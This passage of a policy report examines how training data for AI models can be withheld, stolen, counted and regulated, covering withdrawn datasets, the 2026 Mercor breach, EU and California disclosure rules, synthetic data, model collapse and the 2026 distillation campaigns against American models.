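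DukeMTMC was a data set of video showing more than 2,000 people who happened to walk across the Duke University campus in 2014. By the time its creator withdrew it in 2019, four Chinese surveillance companies and two Chinese military academies had tested software on it or on data sets derived from it, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Other researchers had built the derived data sets, and some withdrew theirs too, but Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, found that one, DukeMTMC-ReID, was still free to download. The centre counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or a data set derived from it.

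VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds* reports that 18 months after the two withdrawals, Princeton researchers found the data sets in more than 120 research papers. Complete copies of MS-Celeb-1M were available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, and 20 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub offered models trained on it.

Withdrawal may still have had some effect. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports a GitHub search for the names of several withdrawn data sets, including MS-Celeb-1M, that found no machine-learning system using them. An earlier count had found 21 projects still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. The two searches may have used different methods, and newer collections of faces had appeared in the meantime. But embarrassment probably played a part, since few researchers want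 to be seen using data that its maker has disowned.

Journals can add to that pressure by retracting papers. Kaggle, a site for sharing data sets, removed a collection of facial images that researchers had used to train models to detect strokes. Journals have since retracted several papers based on suspect data sets of this kind. Even so, at least two more papers used the removed collection this year, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. Retraction also puts no pressure on a company that trains a model privately and publishes no paper.

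LAION-5B, a set of about five billion captioned images, was easier to take back than most data sets because the non-profit behind it distributed links to the images rather than the images themselves. *LAION-5B* (2022) points out that if a website deletes an image, the image automatically drops out of the data set. However, people who downloaded the image earlier still have it.

In December 2023 LAION took down LAION-5B, its list of image links, because a researcher had found links to child sexual abuse material in it. LAION released a new version without those links in August 2024, but removing a link does not change a model already trained on the linked image. By then the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had disclosed that they had trained on parts of LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

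### The Mercor breach

Mercor and its competitors have a much better chance of keeping control of their data, because they sell it to a few customers under contract and have a strong incentive to protect it. Even so, hackers got into Mercor's systems in the spring of 2026.

The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free third-party tool that connects applications to AI services and that developers download millions of times a day. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in it that collected passwords and access keys. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the code within hours, but Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples.

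It is unclear how much of this was training data. The four-terabyte figure comes from the gang, and Smalley reported a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes" in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) lists what Lapsus$ said it had: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents such as passports. Those add up to a little over four terabytes, so the total can't include a large separate store of training data. Some training data could be mixed in with the code, since an environment is itself software.

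Helen Toner, who heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gave a more alarming account of the breach in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She told senators that much of the leaked data could likely be used to train advanced models. Her source is Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Kannegieter is more careful, writing that nobody outside knew how much annotated data had leaked, as opposed to personal details about the experts.

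Mercor's customers also worried that the hackers might have seen some of their methods. A vendor that works for several AI companies learns how each one selects data, instructs its annotators and plans its training. This knowledge may be worth more to a competitor than the data, because the competitor could use it to make more data. Meta stopped its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

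The breach is good evidence that hackers can get into a leading vendor, but weaker evidence that they got much data worth training on. Future intruders could get more useful data, and they might keep the theft secret. Kannegieter raises the possibility that others had already been inside Mercor's systems.

The gang reportedly offered the stolen data for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day (more than $1.5 million). A buyer could not be sure what the files contained, which must have lowered the price. The offer was also for nonexclusive use, so the gang could sell the same files again.

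By July, Mercor was discussing a new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October, even though the theft of its files had cost it Meta's business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage. The investors were presumably interested in Mercor's ability to produce new data, which is harder to copy than the files.

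### A stolen chip and a stolen file

A thief who takes a server with eight AI chips from a data centre can use it or sell it, but not both. The owner will soon notice it is missing, and whoever ends up with the server will have trouble getting it repaired. If the police find it, they can seize it, as they can with a smuggled chip.

A thief who copies a data set leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. Police who seize one copy cannot know how many others exist. Even if they found every copy, models already trained on the data would keep what they had learned.

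Some of the secrets behind chips are also files, but they are harder to exploit than data. Toner points out that a stolen chip design has limited value without access to a leading-edge factory, and TSMC runs most of those. Someone who steals a data set needs chips to use it, but doesn't need access to a factory and may already have the chips.

Kannegieter concludes that if competitors can steal data, the United States should enforce its chip controls more strictly. Kannegieter also calls for the federal government to help data vendors with security, as the National Security Agency does for defence contractors. Spending on security makes sense because it protects data before the first copy gets out.

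### Who pays when exclusion is imperfect

Supporters of data controls can reply that controls are worth having even if some developers evade them. A developer who has to pay for licences, get around blocks or buy stolen files of unknown quality is worse off than one who can take everything freely.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public data trust that would bargain with AI developers on everyone's behalf. A single writer who refuses to let a model train on their work has no bargaining power, because leaving out one person's work hardly affects the model. The trust would control commercial developers' access to web text and to the feedback that paid workers give on models' answers, and would charge developers a share of their revenue. Chan and colleagues argue that developers would struggle to train the most capable models without this data,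 but they acknowledge that a trust can't stop a company from scraping the web itself. Their plan relies on incentives, regulation and checks on what developers have trained on, and it would work mainly with companies that have agreed to take part.

Those companies would also bear most of the burden of weaker measures. A large American developer has to worry about lawsuits, licence fees and its reputation, but it usually has the money to deal with all three. Universities and non-profits share these concerns and have much less money. Many depend on Common Crawl, so they lose access to a site when its owner blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, while a rich company can buy a licence from the owner. *Consent in Crisis* warns that restrictions on the open web will hurt academic research and non-commercial AI as well as the companies they are aimed at.

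Restrictions also favour developers who started early. A company that copied a site in 2021 may still have the pages, while a newcomer that respects robots.txt cannot collect them if the site has since blocked crawlers. The newcomer can fill some of the gap from old public corpora, but these contain no recent material.

Whether data can be withheld from foreign companies depends on the data. A Chinese laboratory can use the public dataset FineWeb as easily as an American one can. It would have more trouble replacing a vendor that keeps building new training environments to order, and stolen environments from last year would be a poor substitute.

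Withholding data would hinder a developer working in secret the least. Such a developer doesn't care about its reputation, has no paper for a journal to retract, and can disguise its crawlers as ordinary browsers. It wouldn't need crawlers for most of its text, because it could download the public corpora onto a few hard drives in a week or so.

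## Can data be measured well enough to write a rule?

A government could regulate anyone who trains on a lot of data, much as it already does with computing power, instead of trying to keep data from developers. The obvious unit for such a rule is the token, since developers already count tokens when they plan a training run.

FLOP totals are an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but two engineers who examine the same training run should get about the same total. If they counted the tokens in the same text, they could get quite different answers without either making a mistake.

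### Counting the same text twice

A tokeniser is the program that splits text into tokens, and developers can design their own. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's new tokeniser fitted an average of 3.94 characters of English into each token, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. An English corpus of 10 trillion tokens under the new tokeniser would be about 12.4 trillion under the old one. Differences between languages can be much larger. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that a translated text could take up to 15 times as many tokens as the original. Lawmakers could avoid most of this variation by naming a standard tokeniser or by counting characters.

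Duplicates are a bigger problem, because web crawls contain many near-copies of the same page and developers disagree about how many to remove. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token corpus was built. Removing near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl releases together left about 4 trillion tokens, while removing them within each release separately left about 20 trillion. When models were trained on equal-sized samples of the two versions, the larger version produced better models, so the stricter method was not simply the more accurate one.

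A rule would also have to specify whether to count text again each time the model trains on it. A developer who makes four passes over a dataset of 2.5 trillion tokens processes 10 trillion tokens. FLOP totals include every pass automatically, because each pass uses the chips again.

Tokens are an awkward unit for measuring anything other than text. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces around 12,000 tokens an hour, so transcripts of a million hours of video come to only about 12 billion tokens. If the developer also trains on the images, the count could be many times higher, depending on how the model divides up each frame.

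Reinforcement-learning environments have no agreed measure of size. An inspector could count the tasks, the lines of code in the simulated software or the attempts the model makes, and each count would give a different picture. The 1,928 tasks that Mercor's specialists wrote would look tiny beside a web corpus, but a model can attempt each task hundreds of times. Such practice can greatly improve a model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, when its reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 training steps. A FLOP total would include this practice, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining, but a count of the text DeepSeek had collected would miss it.

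### Equal counts, unequal models

Lawmakers could settle most of these questions by choosing a tokeniser, a method for removing duplicates and a rule for counting repeated passes, so that everyone counts the same way. But the count would still be a poor guide to how much a model learns from the data.

Penedo and colleagues tested this by making a filtered version of their corpus, called FineWeb-Edu. They had a language model rate several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict its ratings and ran it on the whole corpus. They kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the corpus. They then trained two models of the same design, with just under 2 billion parameters, one on text from the full corpus and the other on text from the filtered version. Each was trained on 350 billion tokens, so the two runs used the same compute.

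The model trained on filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and the model trained on the full corpus scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. The full corpus had already been through basic cleaning, so a comparison with raw web text would probably have shown a wider gap. A stricter filtering cut-off raised scores on knowledge tests further but lowered them on tests of everyday common sense, so a regulator has no single scale of quality by which to adjust a token count.

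The effect can be even larger in post-training. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and chose 1,000 that were well written, difficult and varied. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these questions and worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. For comparison, they trained the same model separately on 1,000 questions picked at random and on the whole collection.

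| Examples used for fine-tuning | AIME 2024, correct out of 30 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49.0% |
| 1,000 picked at random | 11 | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 16 | 58.1% |

Training on the chosen thousand examples worked almost as well as training on a collection 59 times larger, and better than training on a random thousand. The AIME has so few questions that luck could explain part of the difference, but results on the science questions in GPQA Diamond show the same pattern.

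These 1,000 examples could not have taught a model mathematics from scratch. Qwen2.5's developers had pretrained it on up to 18 trillion tokens, and even at 10,000 tokens each, the examples add up to less than a millionth of that. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by fine-tuning two Qwen models of the same size on the same 817 examples. The newer model, which had better pretraining, scored 57.1% on the AIME, and the older one scored 9.2%. The researchers concluded that the examples mainly help a model use knowledge it already has.

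Someone still had to process trillions of tokens first, which offers some support for token thresholds, but it need not have been the developer under inspection. Qwen2.5's weights are free to download, so a developer who starts from them has to collect only the thousand examples.

### What the laws require

Some laws use simple counts to decide which data sales they cover. The US Data Security Program applies to sales of Americans' data that include genomes from more than 100 people, location data from more than 1,000 devices, or health records of more than 10,000 people. These counts make sense because the harm the rule is meant to prevent grows with the number of people exposed, but rules on training data have no equally natural unit.

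Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens" among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. It gives no token threshold and no method for measuring quality, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether a data set is large enough to count toward that decision. Gupta and colleagues found the same gap in other policy documents that refer to "large" amounts of data, and warned that companies could use it to argue for exemptions.

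The Act also requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. For text, the provider selects one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Images have their own ranges, and audio and video are measured in hours.

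The provider estimates how much data remains after filtering and other preparation, and may leave out "dynamic datasets". It may also use a different unit, and it doesn't have to explain how it split the text into tokens. The form therefore lets the provider make most of the choices that can change a count severalfold.

Providers give more detail about where the data came from. They have to name the large public data sets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. For licensed data, they only have to say whether it was text, images or something else. The summary is the closest thing to an official count of training data. The Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while protecting trade secrets, so it would be unfair to criticise it for not measuring danger.

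California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation covering twelve items, including the owners or sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted work. Developers must also give the number of "data points", though this "may be in general ranges" (Counsel Stack, *California § 3111*). The law defines types of data points but not what counts as one, so a developer could presumably count words, documents or images. It also sets no specific penalty, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

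### What companies have disclosed

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the model's training text in the top size band, more than 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI chose the same band for GPT-5.2, which it had released nine months earlier, and Anthropic chose it for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The band has no upper limit, so the three corpora could be nearly the same size or differ tenfold.

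Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared the summaries of 11 models as of July 2026. Six were in the top band and five in the middle band. The top band included xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but also SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face with only 3 billion parameters. By the formula C = 6ND, training a model of that size on one pass over 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's compute threshold. The middle band is no more informative, since its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit. Only the image company Bria gave a more precise figure, up to 19.2 billion tokens.

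OpenAI also ticked the top band, more than a million hours, for both audio and video, but added that it had represented some of this material through transcripts or captions. Its summary doesn't show how much the model learned from the sound and pictures themselves.

Neither company listed the domains it had scraped. OpenAI described general categories, such as patent repositories and government resources. Anthropic did much the same, also mentioning top-level domains such as .com and .org. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl without identifying which releases, so an outsider could not reconstruct even the public part of the data.

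More companies now publish at least a summary of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. By early December the AI Accountability Lab had found 80, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*, though it listed another 46 models that seemed to need one. Much of the rise is probably due to the EU's enforcement powers, which began in August and allow fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lab gave its best grades mostly to small or open developers, such as the French company Pleias. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

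The Californian disclosures are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems on one short page and puts their data at "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video combined. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* quotes Anthropic's figure as "billions of tokens". That may be literally true, since ten trillion is ten thousand billion, but a reader would expect a corpus about a thousand times smaller than the one in Anthropic's EU filing for Claude Opus 5. xAI has sued to block the California law, arguing that it compels speech.

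*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A food inspector can check a label by testing the product in a laboratory, but tests that look for training data in a finished model are too unreliable to check a developer's disclosure. Even a perfect test could not measure the total amount of data used. Someone could download the public data sets behind a fully open model and count the tokens, but would still have to trust the developer that it used nothing else. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in its disclosure form correctly and demand corrections, but the Commission says the office will not check whether particular works were used.

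### A rule at ten trillion tokens

Suppose a government requires developers to report any model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and submit it for testing. A developer plans the textbook run described earlier, with 0.9 trillion parameters, 18 trillion tokens and close to 10^26 FLOP. It wants to avoid the tests, so it changes the plan in three steps.

| Change to the plan | Tokens in the corpus | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) |
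|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 18 trillion | 18 trillion | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Use a tokeniser with longer tokens | 14.5 trillion | 14.5 trillion | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| Discard the worse half of the text | 7.2 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Train on the rest two and a half times | 7.2 trillion | 18 trillion | 9.7 × 10^25 |

The first change assumes the same improvement that Meta made between Llama 2 and Llama 3. After the last change, the corpus is well below the threshold, but the run uses as much compute as before. The model could easily be better than the one originally planned. Penedo and colleagues discarded more than 90% of their text and got higher scores with the same compute. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues estimated that four passes over the same text were worth at least three passes over fresh text. Both results come from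 much smaller models, so the developer would be taking some risk. But many companies already use these methods for other reasons, so an inspector could hardly call them evasion.

The government could respond by counting tokens processed, including repeats. The developer could then train a larger model on less text. A model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 9.9 trillion tokens, would stay under the limit and use almost the same compute as the original. With only about six tokens per parameter, it would be less efficient than the original and more expensive to run. But the developer could make up for this with extra compute, which the rule doesn't limit.

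Lowering the threshold would not help much either. SmolLM3-3B was already trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, and a lower limit would cover many more small models that their makers have trained for a long time to keep them cheap to run. To separate these from frontier models, the government would also have to consider model size. The natural way is to multiply the tokens processed by the number of parameters, which is the formula for training compute without its factor of six.

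## Data made by models: synthetic text, copied outputs and self-generated experience

Controls on scraping, sales and theft are designed for training data that developers get from other people. But developers now make a growing share of their data with models, by having models write text, collecting answers from a competitor's model, or letting a model practise on tasks that software can mark. None of these methods needs a new human-written corpus, though each depends on something else that a government might try to control.

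### Rewriting the web

Much synthetic text starts from text that people wrote. In a rewriting pipeline, a model restates a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. The developer filters out the failures and mixes the rest with ordinary web pages. The facts stay roughly the same, but a messy forum post becomes easier to learn from. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters rewrite pages from C4. Adding the rewritten pages made pretraining about three times as fast.

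In a generation pipeline, the developer gives the model only a seed, such as a topic or a snippet of code, and asks for a textbook chapter or a worked problem. Without varied seeds, a model tends to produce the same few problems repeatedly. Software then checks what it can, for example by running the code or by having the model solve a problem several times and discarding the problem if the answers disagree.

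Microsoft relied heavily on both methods for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. Generated text made up 40% of the tokens that phi-4 processed in pretraining, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%. Phi-4 scored 56.1% on the science questions in GPQA, while GPT-4o, which had written much of phi-4's training data, scored 50.6%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o scored 39%. Phi-4's small size explains part of that gap, but practice problems are also a poor way to teach facts that they don't contain.

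For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to find out how much synthetic text to use. Training only on text rewritten by a model was no better than training only on web text. Models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than with web text alone, at least when there was plenty of data. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Textbook-style text that a model had generated from scratch did worse, and training on it alone noticeably raised the error on many kinds of text. Using a generator larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably improve the training data.

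Rewriting can also get more out of a scarce source. While developing its Kimi K2 model in 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared training on the same factual text ten times with training once on each of ten rewritten versions. The model answered 23.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly after training on the repeated text and 28.9% after training on the rewritten versions.

### What synthetic text costs

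Writing a token takes a model about two operations per parameter, a third of what it takes to train on one. Reading the original page costs about as much as writing the new version, so for pages of similar length:

C ≈ 4 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in the model doing the rewriting, and D is the number of tokens it writes. Suppose the developer of the textbook run of 10^26 FLOP wants a third of its 18 trillion tokens rewritten by a model with 8 billion parameters:

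4 × 8 × 10^9 × 6 × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 0.2% of the training run. At the speed assumed earlier, generating the text would take 56 H100 chips 100 days. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, so the real number might be a few hundred, compared with 29,000 for training.

Phi-4's synthetic text took far more compute to generate, relative to the size of the run, because a large model produced the text used to train a small one. Generating it took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Pretraining phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the training formula. A quarter of that is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or the output of about 60 H100s running for 100 days.

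In both cases the developer uses chips to generate data instead of negotiating with a publisher or a vendor. This makes the developer only slightly more dependent on chip suppliers, because anyone equipped for frontier training has more than enough chips to generate the text too. Some developers can also use synthetic text that others have published. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a public corpus from 2024, includes 1.9 trillion tokens of it, and this text is as easy to copy as the web pages it was made from.

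### Model collapse

When each generation of models trains on text from the one before, quality can decline with each generation. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a word appears once in every million words. Even if a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, a million-word sample of its output has a 37% chance of missing the word, and a new model trained only on that sample could not learn it. Unusual facts and phrasings disappear in the same way, until only the most common patterns are left.

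Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the models' performance declined only slightly.

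Few developers would throw away their human-written text after each round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing it makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. If each generation's data is added to what was there before, the error is at most:

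E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, the error after ten generations is ten times that of the first generation. If the synthetic data is added to the earlier data instead, the error after ten generations is at most 1.55 times that of the first, and it never exceeds 1.65 times however many generations follow. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

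*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is more pessimistic. In its theoretical model, even with a small fixed share of synthetic data, adding more data can eventually stop improving the results. The two findings are compatible, because an error can stay within bounds and still stop falling. In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature, some of which conflict. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text. They saw no model collapse with rewritten pages, but did see signs of it with textbook-style text.

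Model collapse seems unlikely to force developers to go back to people for fresh text as long as they can keep the human text they already have. Public web crawls from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 contain very little model output and are still available to download.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also get synthetic text from a better model than its own. In distillation, it sends questions to a stronger "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" on them. The original technique, from 2015, trained the student on the teacher's internal probabilities, which customers of a commercial model often can't see. Toner explains that distillation today often just means having one model write training data for another. Companies often do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions.

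AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

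In its paper on the R1 model (2025), DeepSeek reported that a small model improved far more by learning from a larger model's outputs than by practising on its own. It tried both methods on the same Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, a much larger model, it scored 72.6%. DeepSeek added that going beyond the existing frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

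### The 2026 campaigns

Companies that sell access to leading American models generally forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of doing this through over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google published similar accusations around the same time. CyberScoop reported in September that Anthropic blamed seven China-based labs for campaigns since February.

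| Company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million |

The September figure for Moonshot comes from *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The Alibaba figure comes from ThePrint, which reports that the exchanges ran from May to July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day.

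These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But the US government has backed the general accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies. The advisory alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

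### How much copying explains

The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. DeepSeek had put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, which many people took as proof that frontier AI could be cheap. According to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies objected that this figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. It also leaves out earlier research, because it covers only the chip time for the official training run.

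Toner accepts that the distillation took place, but told senators in April that it was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies keep up. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, but it can't copy a whole model, and Chinese engineers also develop their own ideas. Reuters reported that a US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, pointing to advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

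The number of exchanges shows how much was copied, not how much the student improved. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the improvement is hard to measure from outside. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo that also calls for government action, notes that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and don't always help. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable to build Kimi K3, several researchers replied that the evidence was missing and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

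Better evidence came in October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early signs that new defences had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

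The following month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. Another source told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. A handful of anonymous sources is weak evidence, but if they are right, copying mattered enough that losing it caused delays. Toner's view also gets some support from Z.ai's release of GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was late. Z.ai said that a new design let GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models about three or four times its size.

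### What the US government has done

In April 2026 the White House science office accused foreign companies of "industrial-scale" copying in a memo, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The accusation about Kimi K3 followed in July, and the joint advisory in September.

The government has been slower to act. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List of restricted firms ahead of a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping, to avoid raising tensions with China. By mid-October the government had listed no Chinese model company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

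The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Critics complain that the bill defines wrongful distillation largely by whether someone broke a company's terms of service, which the company can rewrite at any time. In November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill (Hansen, 2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). A separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defences against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

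Many of the proposed punishments would restrict access to hardware. IAPS and Just Security both want to put the offending companies on the Entity List, which would make it harder for them to buy advanced chips. As a next step, Just Security proposes barring American cloud companies from renting them training compute, and it would block their assets only if nothing else worked. Prosecutors could bring charges for stealing trade secrets, but nobody knows whether a court would count a model's answers as trade secrets, and defendants in China would be beyond the prosecutors' reach.

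### Can a government control exports of text?

TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* argues that export controls suit objects that cross borders and can be counted, unlike a model's answers. Anthropic replies that copying at scale still requires advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

A rough calculation shows how far that reply holds. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba yielded 10,000 tokens worth training on, which is probably generous. The total would be 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Training a student the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, would take:

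6 × 37 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

About 100 H100s could do that in 100 days. Generating the teacher model's answers also takes chips, but those belong to the American provider, and the distiller only pays to use them. Chip restrictions would therefore hardly interfere with the copying, but they have much more effect on the rest of the project. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took ten times as much compute as this example, and a developer also needs chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad, according to The Business Times.

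An American company can refuse to produce text for someone trying to copy its model, even though customs officers can't stop the text once it exists, as TechRadar points out. Few companies offer models good enough to be worth copying, so this is a stronger chokepoint for data than anything on the open web. But Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose requests ran to trillions of tokens, and Toner warns that stricter checks would also get in the way of legitimate customers.

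Controls on copying models are also only as effective as those of the least careful provider. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta. If a model's weights are free to download, no provider can refuse access, and anyone can generate as many answers as their chips allow. Providers also can't take back answers they have already given.

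### Practice in place of examples

Reinforcement learning also produces training data, because the model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks. As training improves the model, it makes new and better attempts. This data didn't exist before the training run, and the developer may delete it afterwards.

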